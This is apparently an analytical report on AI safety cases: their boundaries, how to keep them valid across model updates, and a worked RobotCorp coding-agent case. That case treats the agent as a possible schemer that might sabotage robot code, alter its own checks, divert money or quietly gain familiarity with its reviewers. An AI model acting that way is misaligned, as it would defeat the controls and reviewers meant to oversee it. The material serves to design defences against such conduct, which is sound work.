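A company-wide report can cover working practices that every model shares and harms that build up across models, such as one model leaving a gap in monitoring software that a later model exploits. But such a report is harder to connect to a decision about a single release. Zvi objects that Anthropic's policy has no gate that a model must pass before deployment, and that the company itself judges whether its argument is strong enough. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards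 in a 186-page report. Because that judgement covers a group of models and a set of practices, an outsider who disagreed would have to work out which model or practice to challenge.

Google DeepMind's framework focuses more on decisions about individual deployments. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and alert thresholds that give early warning that a model is approaching one. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Under the September 2025 version of the framework, if a model reaches a critical level, the company also reviews a safety case before an external launch to establish that it has reduced the risks from that capability to an acceptable level. That version extended these reviews to large-scale internal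 deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The capability test is about the model, while the safety case has to be about a launch and its safeguards, a distinction that authors can easily blur, as the scheming case showed.

### Who answers for the shared part

A duty attached to the model is easy to assign because usually one company trained it and can say which version it released. An auditor can check that the report on the model exists and repeat some of its tests. But such a duty can miss risks that arise when the model is built into a product. Suppose a software firm uses a general-purpose model to build a product that ranks job applicants for employers. The model's provider may have excellent evidence about weapons and hacking risks but know nothing about how the product treats applicants who took five years off to raise children.

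When a legal duty applies to the system, that question falls to someone who knows the answer matters. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a company whose changes turn an AI system into a high-risk one may become its new provider and take on a provider's duties. The original supplier then doesn't have to answer for uses it never intended. But the new provider may have no access to the weights or the training data, and CERRE notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to establish.

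The shared model can then go unexamined even if every integrator does its job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 firms build ranking products on the same model, and that the model lowers the chance of an interview from 20% to 17% for applicants with a career gap. Each firm tests its product on 100 applicants with a gap and 100 without. In a test that small, chance alone will often produce a difference of more than three percentage points, so most firms will find nothing convincing. Combining the results for all 60,000 applicants would make the flaw obvious, because chance would rarely produce a difference of even one point. But no firm has the combined results, and the model's provider has no duty to assess hiring.

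The EU regulates both the model and the systems built on it, and requires the model's provider to give integrators documentation about its capabilities and limitations. This is better than regulating only one layer, but the documentation does less than a component case would. The ranking firms can learn from it what the model does badly, yet it need not contain an argument that the model is good enough for any stated use. The requirement also doesn't make anyone collect the 300 sets of results.

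## Keeping the boundary valid when parts change

A provider's documentation for integrators describes a model as it was on one day, and a safety case does the same for whatever is inside its boundary. Both can go out of date when the things they describe change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026. A customer whose safety case named version 3.7 then had evidence about a model it no longer used, although its own software had not changed.

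An author can list events that end a safety case, but someone has to notice them, whereas an expiry date works regardless. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore combines the two, with reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone finds a new risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that the author should state the limits of validity as model versions, deployment contexts and capability thresholds, because even a good case "degrades silently" without them.

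### Who makes the change, and who has to find out

Whether a change happens inside or outside the boundary depends on whose safety case it is. The table compares a provider's case for its served model with a customer's case for an agent built on that model.

| Change after approval | Provider's case | Customer's case |
|---|---|---|
| New model version behind the same name | Inside | Outside |
| Revised classifier or provider's system prompt | Inside | Outside |
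| New tool or wider permissions for the agent | Outside | Inside |
| Memory that the agent builds up | Outside, unless the provider stores it | Inside |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | Outside, unless the provider runs it | Inside |
| Better scaffold published by someone else | Outside | Outside, until the customer adopts it |
| New users | Inside, if the provider opens the accounts | Inside, if the customer does |

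A safety case's author can test a change inside the boundary before making it. Memory is an exception, because it changes with every task and nobody approves each addition. The author has to detect changes outside the boundary, and whoever makes them may not announce them.

Customers can detect some of these changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that requests a single token every hour and records the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 services, but had no way to confirm them. Two providers declined to share details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that detects changes from ordinary generated text but cannot identify what caused a change in an application's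 behaviour. An alarm from either method is a reason to repeat tests, but it is not evidence that the model has become dangerous.

### How far behaviour moves

Most updates do little harm, but a sizeable minority make something worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether different versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met particular requirements, and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

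A safety case may depend on unstated behaviour too. If an agent has always asked before deleting files, its owner may never have written an instruction to do so. A new version that follows instructions more closely could stop asking.

Small tests suggest that a model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, though chance variation could also explain a single failure.

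*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more striking case with a dated version of GPT-4o, which customers would expect to stay fixed. The researchers used it as an evaluator and measured how closely other agents' preferences were coupled to it. The coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. They checked that the procedure and model name were the same and concluded that only an unannounced update could explain the difference. A fault in the set-up might also produce eight exact zeros, so the result is a reason to monitor fixed versions but doesn't prove that they often change.

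### Tying claims to indicators

Engineers have traditionally written a safety case before a system enters service and expected it to last. On this view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise it in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, an argument that has to change because of what happens in operation was invalid from the start. A dynamic safety case is one its owner expects to revise. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* set out the idea with an aviation example, and Cârlan and colleagues proposed it for general-purpose models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

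UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, supplies a way to link a claim to data from operation. It requires safety performance indicators, each of which is a metric with a threshold attached to one claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the owner must treat the claim as false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, break the process into steps, which a provider could apply to a claim that its classifier blocks at least 95% of harmful answers:

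1. Define the indicator. The provider tests the classifier every week on 500 new harmful answers and sets the threshold at 95%.
2. Collect and analyse violations. If the rate falls to 91%, staff look for the cause and estimate how much the risk has risen.
3. Respond. Staff can revise the safety case, restrict the service or change the classifier.

A car company responding to a violation might lower its cars' top speed, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. A provider of a hosted model has similar options.

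Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, which count incidents, from leading indicators, which give warning before a loss. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators matter even more for a model that could help with a weapon, because the first incident could be the catastrophe the safety case was meant to prevent.

Indicators can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. The classifier might block 97% of the weekly test answers and still miss a new kind of attack. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs when no indicator for a lower-level claim has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators is incomplete.

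Tools can automate part of the revision. The framework in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), designed for autonomous systems, reopens claims after a software update or a persistent alert. Each reopened claim comes with an estimated cost for new evidence, and engineers can then plan a proof, a simulation or a manual review. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to update confidence in a claim while the system is running.

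*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which covers robots that work beside people, describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce. Of the 112 studies reviewed in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, at most 10% linked claims to monitoring in operation and decisions based on it. Company policies can also be vague about when to update a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

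### Following a change through the argument

Once someone has noticed a change, the safety case's author has to decide how much of the case to redo. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide this work into damage and recovery. The author first expresses the change as a challenge to a particular piece of evidence, requirement or stated condition, then follows the argument upwards to every claim that depends on the challenged item. A changed condition also affects all the claims below it, because they were made under that condition.

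In one example, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within five seconds. One branch of the argument uses an analysis of the software, which gave a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and another uses tests. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool. The first branch no longer holds, but the test results still support the five-second claim, so the rest of the safety case need not change. The engineers correct the tool, repeat the analysis and restore the branch.

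Software can trace these links, but an engineer must decide which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid's tool deliberately marks everything that a change might affect. They advise recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong decision could hide the most serious consequence of a change.

The result determines the scale of the work:

- No recheck is needed if every affected claim still holds, for reasons the author has recorded.
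- A partial recheck is enough if new evidence of the same kind can restore the damaged claims, as in the reactor example.
- A full new case is needed if the change removes a premise that the top claim cannot do without, or alters a condition that applies to most of the argument.

This method helps less when the changed part is the model itself. A new pump affects the claims about pumping, but new weights could affect any claim about what an agent does, so the tracing may mark almost every claim as affected. The safety case's author would like to retest only the tasks where performance is most likely to have dropped. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests that a general way to identify those tasks is unlikely. On one set of programming tasks, a signal predicted the drops noticeably better for one update of the Qwen models than for the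 next.

The speed of change is another difficulty. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems with over a million lines of code, whose engineers analyse every code change before making it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that generated code, new prompts and adaptive workflows can change agentic systems too fast for people to maintain the safety argument by hand.

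### Adding web search to an agent that lacked knowledge

Suppose a university gives biology students a study assistant and runs the model on its own servers. The model's developer filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant gives nobody significant help in making a biological weapon. A separate claim is that students' questions never leave the university. The university then wants to add web search.

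| Claim | Evidence before the change | Effect of web search |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous knowledge | It scores 26% on four-option questions, where chance is 25% | None, because the weights are the same |
| Nothing else supplies that knowledge | The assistant has no search tool and accepts no uploads | The claim is now false |
| Nobody can retrain the model | Access controls on the servers | None, if the search tool cannot reach the weights |
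| Questions stay inside the university | The servers block outgoing connections | The claim is now false, because a search sends text out |

The top claim is no longer supported, because it depends on the second row as well as the first. Someone who checked only the model would find nothing to redo, since the test result in the first row is still accurate. Tracing also shows damage to the privacy claim, which is unrelated to weapons.

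For recovery, Kelly and McDermid ask whether the author can weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions or find more evidence. The university will not accept a weaker claim about weapons. It could restrict the search tool to a copy of selected textbooks on its own servers, which would also keep students' questions inside the university. Testers would then repeat the questions with the tool switched on. A score of 27% would support a narrower claim that the textbooks don't supply the missing knowledge. This is a partial recheck, though every new batch of textbooks would require another test.

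If students need the open web and the university gives the assistant access to it, the score might rise to 61%. The university could then no longer argue that the assistant lacks dangerous knowledge. It would have to show either that the assistant helps no more than an ordinary search engine, which requires a trial with people, or that safeguards block dangerous answers. Either would be a new argument for the top claim, although the university could still use its evidence about retraining.

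### Fixed versions or margins

The strictest policy is that any change of model invalidates the safety case. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires an organisation to suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes, and to reinstate it only after it passes validation again. It allows no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers of agents. RobotCorp's revalidation rule is similar. One good reason for the policy is that a monitor may compare the agent with a baseline recorded under the old model, so it could raise false alarms or, worse, miss real problems.

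Staying on a fixed model version delays such interruptions but cannot prevent them, because providers retire old models. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the usual lifetime of a model as 12 to 18 months after general release, and notes that one user's question may pass through several model calls. If a product uses five models and each lasts 15 months, the owner has to replace four a year. If testing each replacement takes six weeks, that is 24 weeks of testing a year just to keep the product running.

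The notice period may also be short. *Auditing a Moving Target* lists OpenAI's stated notice as six months, with less for specialised variants and previews. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for a version of GPT-4.1. Google states a two-week minimum for previews but none for stable versions.

Strict control of changes can make a system less safe. If each daily classifier update in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example invalidated the safety case, the developer would have to choose between keeping the case valid and keeping the defence up to date.

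The alternative is to leave a margin and approve a class of changes in advance. Kelly and McDermid compare a safety margin to a car's crumple zone, because the margin absorbs a change before it reaches the higher-level claims. Suppose an agent is allowed to make serious errors in at most 1% of tasks and makes them in 0.4% at approval. The owner could allow changes to the prompt without a new case as long as the measured rate stays below 0.7%.

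Small changes can use up this margin unnoticed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a pattern for arguing that an update caused no statistically significant decline from the previous version. If each update adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, the agent exceeds the 1% limit after seven updates. Each increase would be very hard to detect, since even the first would require about 70,000 test tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detection. The owner should therefore compare every version with the original limit as well as with its predecessor.

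*RADE* (2026) offers a cheaper check for individual updates, which is to measure how often two successive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or asking a person:

*D* = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If 12 of 1,000 test requests have a different outcome, staff can inspect those 12. The measure doesn't detect a correct answer becoming a wrong one, because the outcome is still an answer, so testers also have to score correctness. *RADE* recommends using new test requests alongside a permanent set.

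Margins work for changes that move a measured risk by small amounts, but not for a change like adding web search, which removes a premise. For an agent with serious access, it would be sensible to fix the weights, tools and permissions, and to allow prompt edits and classifier updates within a tested margin. The customer still needs enough notice to test a replacement before the provider retires the fixed version. Otherwise the customer has to switch the agent off or run it without a valid safety case. Customers that run published weights on their own computers avoid that deadline.

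## Proposed rules for the boundary, tried on one coding agent

Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case from the side of the customer, an imaginary company called RobotCorp. The company wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for its robots, which work in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. In the draft, RobotCorp requires a new model version to pass validation before it can merge code. The draft is detailed enough to try out the rules that engineers and researchers have proposed for drawing a boundary.

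### What the draft claims

The top claim is that RobotCorp's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. If the company renewed the case every quarter, it would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 2,500 a year.

Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole life of the robots that contain the agent's code. The three months therefore seem to limit when the agent writes code, not when the harm occurs, though the claim could be clearer. A single injury, such as a crushed hand, would not breach the claim unless the loss exceeded $10 million.

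The claim covers every configuration that RobotCorp uses during the three months. Barrett and colleagues define a configuration by its model version, scaffold and permission set. An agent that is waiting for validation may still propose code.

The team then divided the permitted risk by cause.

| Cause of the harm | Permitted risk | Where the argument belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate misuse case |
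| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate case for mistakes |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | This case |

These add up to 1 in 10,000, but three-quarters of the total is allocated to cases that the team did not write. The remaining quarter, 1 in 40,000, has to cover both harm through product code and harm that the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems, such as taking money or altering a contract. The draft assigns all of it to product code, which leaves nothing for direct harm. Barrett and colleagues note that they had not yet set these last allocations.

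### Inside and outside

The assured system includes the model as RobotCorp has configured it, with its scaffold and permissions. It also includes the checks on the agent's code, the changes to the robots that limit harm from bad code, and monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems.

The base model is part of the environment, along with the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the person who makes the decision. RobotCorp therefore has to show how the agent behaves in the company's software process but does not have to explain how Google trained the model.

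The planned controls are automatic checks on every change before it enters the product code, human review, a way to suspend the agent and withdraw its work, and physical limits that constrain the robots even if the software is wrong. The team assumed an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, so the argument does not depend on a person outwitting the agent.

### Why the first framing failed

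RobotCorp first wanted to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use throughout the company. The team could not rely on Google DeepMind's scheming case, so it had no argument that a model which might have its own aims was safe to use anywhere in the company.

The team therefore widened the system to include the software process and the robots. It also replaced the decision to deploy with a funding decision made by the head of product development at a project gate. Finally, it limited the agent to product development, partly because an agent that helped the safety engineers might build the tools meant to check it.

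Widening the system helps because two moderately good barriers can together be as reliable as one that is almost perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent tries to sabotage a robot once in three months. If the code checks are the only barrier, they must miss no more than 1 in 40,000 such attempts, and testers would need about 120,000 trial changes without a miss to be 95% confident of that. If the system also includes the robots' physical limits, and these fail independently of the checks, each barrier can miss 1 in 200, because 200 × 200 = 40,000, and each needs only about 600 trials. This works for injuries but not for every kind of harm in the definition. A limit on how hard a robot can push does not stop faulty code from halting a customer's production line and costing $11 million.

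Changing the decision from deployment to funding mattered at least as much as widening the system boundary. Even with the wider boundary, RobotCorp could not have justified deployment, because none of the new controls existed. A case for funding only has to show that a deployment case would be possible if the controls work. The team changed the boundary and the decision in the same trial, so the trial does not show how much the wider boundary would have helped by itself. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the funding decision also lacked an argument of its own, since nobody had compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity.

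### The doubts still open

The team did this exercise only on paper and marked the evidence for the new controls "to be gathered". It did not assess confidence because the case was too immature.

Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters and mark only one as superseded. Eleven concern the inability argument inherited from Google DeepMind, which the team planned to delete. The other six would remain:

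- The agent may act faster than people can respond.
- The code checks are enough only if they do not fail for the same reason.
- One of the planned controls has no established practice behind it, so nobody knows what standard it should meet.
- Nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000.
- Long use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways that nobody can foresee.
- Staff who are not allowed to use the agent might use it without anyone noticing.

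Barrett and colleagues doubt that more evidence or a better argument could settle the question about employees' behaviour. They also point out that suspending the agent doesn't fix code in robots that customers already own. For those robots, RobotCorp would have to rely on the physical limits, an audit of the shipped software and, if necessary, a recall. One team member was not sure that an audit and recall would work at scale.

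### Five rules

No accepted rule exists for deciding whether the team drew the right boundary. Ziosi and colleagues found little practical guidance on how to set boundaries consistently for AI systems that are modular, reused in many settings and part of complex supply chains, and they list this as an open problem in risk management. They classify it as a challenge to established risk management rather than a failure to apply it, so RobotCorp could not solve it just by following existing standards more carefully. They deliberately propose no solution and assign the work to regulators, standards bodies, supply-chain experts, and developers of models and of products built on them.

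Safety engineering and the newer work on AI do supply candidates. The table applies five of them to RobotCorp.

| Rule | Model | Scaffold | Oversight staff | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include what the designers control | Settings and choice of version inside, weights outside | Inside | Inside | Inside, though control weakens after sale |
| Include what the argument relies on, or check it as an assumption | Outside, with the version as a checked assumption | Inside | Inside | Inside, because of their physical limits |
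| Include every part on a path to harm | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside, with the customers' workplaces |
| Fix an exact configuration | Inside, as a named version | Inside, with its permissions | Left out | Left out |
| Stack cases for product, generic application and specific application | In Google's product case | In the generic application case | In the specific application case | Type of robot in the generic case, installed robots in the specific one |

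### Include what the designers control

The control rule from Leveson and Thomas gives a clear answer for the scaffold, which RobotCorp builds, and for the reviewers, whom it employs.

The model is harder to place because RobotCorp chooses its version, instructions and tools but does not control its weights. A glossary from the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, quotes the rule and explains that a boundary need not match any physical or software separation and may mark only a division of responsibility. The same running model can therefore be partly inside RobotCorp's boundary and partly outside it.

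Under this rule, RobotCorp should also include its finance and legal departments, which it controls as firmly as it controls its reviewers. Barrett and colleagues left corporate functions in the environment, yet their draft claims that the agent cannot divert money to pay for computing or change the contract under which Google supplies the model. Someone in those departments would have to provide evidence for this claim, perhaps by showing that two people approve every payment.

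The rule is least useful for things that strongly affect the risk but that RobotCorp cannot control, such as how Google trains the model and what happens in a customer's factory. RobotCorp designed the robot and wrote the manual, but it cannot stop a supervisor from moving a workbench closer to the robot's arm.

### Include what the argument relies on

Under a different rule, if a step in the argument would fail without some part, the author either includes that part and gives evidence for it, or states an assumption about it and has somebody check the assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly asks an author to list the assumptions behind a claim and identify those that several pieces of evidence share.

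This rule brings in parts that few people would think of as belonging to a robot. RobotCorp's argument assumes that the agent cannot alter the tools that check its code, so those tools belong inside the boundary, together with a record of who built them. Tests that the agent wrote are a problem because they would be both evidence about the agent and its own work. The people who write the requirements also belong inside, because if they ask for the wrong thing, the agent can do exactly as they say and somebody can still get hurt.

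The rule also exposes the draft's unchecked assumption that the agent will not touch the safety case or take part in the decision. Only a policy forbids this, and Barrett and colleagues note that a breach might go undetected. RobotCorp would have to enforce the policy in software or find a way to check that staff follow it.

The boundary then changes with the argument. While the draft includes the inability branch, RobotCorp needs to know how good the model is at stealth. Once RobotCorp deletes that branch and treats the model as a capable adversary, it mainly needs to know which version is running. Changing the boundary this way can save a lot of work, but an author can also leave out an awkward part of the system by writing an argument that never mentions it.

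Honest authors can miss things in the same way. After writing the draft, the team compared it with British government guidance on employees who misuse their access. They found that the draft did not consider whether the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff or help an outsider get into its systems. No step of the argument mentioned either possibility, so someone applying the rule to that argument would not have added them.

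### Include every part on a path to harm

The team could have found those possibilities earlier by tracing more ways harm could happen. Under the pathway rule, the author starts with the losses, works out how the agent could cause each one, and puts every part involved inside the boundary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* used this kind of analysis partly to list every system whose failure could lead to harm.

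One path at RobotCorp runs from the agent's code through the checks and reviewers to a robot, and then to the person working beside it. Another runs through the finance system. An analysis of such paths led the team to look for ways to prevent harm and limit damage after bad code had got through, and the team adapted its system and safety argument. Without the analysis, it might have kept trying to perfect the code review.

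This rule produces the widest boundary of the five. The boundary includes Google's model and the customers' workplaces, although RobotCorp has little evidence about either and would have to rely on assumptions. One team member was uneasy that the draft assumed people near the robots would behave in the way the rules depend on. RobotCorp could reduce that worry by watching how people work at a few customers' sites, but it could not do this at every site.

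The rule also needs a way to handle mixed causes. The RobotCorp draft assigns each scenario to one branch according to its dominant cause, so that the permitted risks can be added up, but the team had not tested this on scenarios with more than one cause. Suppose a dishonest employee asks the agent for a customer's data, and the agent uses the request as cover for something it was going to do anyway. The people writing the misuse and scheming cases might each leave this scenario to the other case, so that neither case would cover it even though both writers had thought of it. Barrett and colleagues say that leaving such scenarios to another case was reasonable for a research exercise, but in a real project it might mean that the team had concentrated on the wrong paths.

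### Fix an exact configuration

The configuration rule helps the author decide when evidence has expired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that small changes matter for AI because a model's behaviour depends closely on the instructions and documents it receives, and because people may discover new abilities in it after deployment.

RobotCorp's three-part configuration specifies the agent precisely but leaves out the reviewers and the robots. If RobotCorp halved the number of reviewers or fitted its robots with a stronger arm, the configuration would stay the same and the agent would still be allowed to merge code. Barrett and colleagues know that the reviewers matter. Their tests of whether the decision-maker understands the case include the question of what would happen if the reviewers' capacity were halved. Anyone who can answer it would want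 RobotCorp to repeat the validation after such a cut.

The agent could also become more effective without any change to the three parts. One team member worried that the agent would build up context and become familiar with the code and its reviewers without triggering a new validation.

RobotCorp could add more items to the configuration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would include the robot's body, the conditions it works in, and who has authority over what. But each extra item can change, and any change stops the agent from merging code until validation is complete. Suppose each item changes once every two months and validation takes a week. With three items, RobotCorp would expect 4.5 changes in three months, so the agent could not merge code for about 4.5 of the 13 weeks. With six items, this rises to 9 weeks, and the company might reasonably conclude that the agent was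 no longer worth having. Managers would then be under pressure to shorten validation or to call a change too small to count.

### Stack separate cases

Railway engineers divide the work between several safety cases. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2018), the European standard for electronic signalling systems, distinguishes safety cases for generic products, generic applications and specific applications. A generic product might be a sensor that detects trains. A generic application might be a level crossing design that uses the sensor, and a specific application would be the crossing on one particular road.

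*Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, from Ireland's railway regulator (CRR), allows an applicant to refer to generic cases to avoid repeating work, but only the case for the specific application can support approval to put equipment into service. That case has to define its physical, functional and legal boundaries and describe every interface, including those with the safety management systems of the companies that run the trains and the track.

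CENELEC intends that once one country's authority has accepted a generic product or application, other countries' authorities can accept it without reassessing it. This does not extend to specific applications, because a crossing that is safe on a quiet lane may be dangerous next to a school. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the edition meant to replace the current one, keeps the same arrangement.

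*AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. It treats the boundary as relative, so an agent and its safeguards can together become one component of a larger system, which then needs its own assurance. For example, RobotCorp's agent writes software for a robot, and the robot becomes part of a car factory. If the agent were later to write software for laboratory robots, RobotCorp could keep Google's product case and much of the generic case, and write a new specific case.

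The main problem is that model developers do not yet provide component cases, so the lowest layer is missing. A component case for a general-purpose model would also be harder to write than one for a sensor, which has a single function.

CENELEC also limits the standard to functional safety, which depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, and leaves most of cybersecurity to other standards. An agent that might pursue its own aims does not fit easily under either functional safety or cybersecurity.

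The boundary could also leave out oversight staff. Risktec's consultancy page *CSM-RA and EN 50126* notes that the scope of a companion railway standard does not mention operational or organisational changes, which a separate European risk assessment method covers. A company that borrowed only the signalling standards might double its reviewers' workload without reopening the safety case. The Irish checklist makes this less likely because it requires applicants to use the European method too.

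### Where the rules agree and conflict

All five rules put the scaffold inside a safety case, and all except the layered approach clearly put it inside RobotCorp's safety case. RobotCorp builds the scaffold, its safety argument depends on the scaffold, and every action the agent takes passes through it. None of the rules would allow RobotCorp to treat Google's evidence about the model as sufficient evidence that its robots are safe.

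Four of the rules also include the oversight staff. The configuration rule does not, but RobotCorp could correct this without revalidating the system every time the staff changes. It could limit how many code changes each reviewer handles a day, and suspend the agent's right to merge code when a reviewer exceeds the limit.

The rules conflict over the model because the pathway rule requires RobotCorp to include it, while the control rule requires RobotCorp to leave out the weights. The draft avoids this conflict by assuming the worst about the model and relying on controls that RobotCorp owns. RobotCorp can therefore write a safety case without Google's help, but it has to pay for controls it might not need if it knew more about the model.

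Exact configurations are also hard to combine with layered cases. A generic case is valuable because many companies can use it, but a claim about an exact configuration applies to very few. Google could compromise by writing a product case for one model version and a stated range of tools and permissions, which RobotCorp could use as long as its agent stayed within that range. A wider range would help more customers, but Google would have to test more combinations and start again when it replaced the model version.

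The rules differ most on the customer's factory, where an injury would happen. The factory is on the path to harm, but RobotCorp does not control it. Under the reliance rule, RobotCorp could state an assumption, for example that nobody works within 1.5 metres of the robot while it is lifting. With layered cases, the factory would write its own safety case and take the 1.5-metre distance from RobotCorp's. Either approach could work, but if an update to the agent's code made the robot swing further, RobotCorp would have to tell every factory that uses the robot. Each factory would then have to move its workbenches before installing the update.
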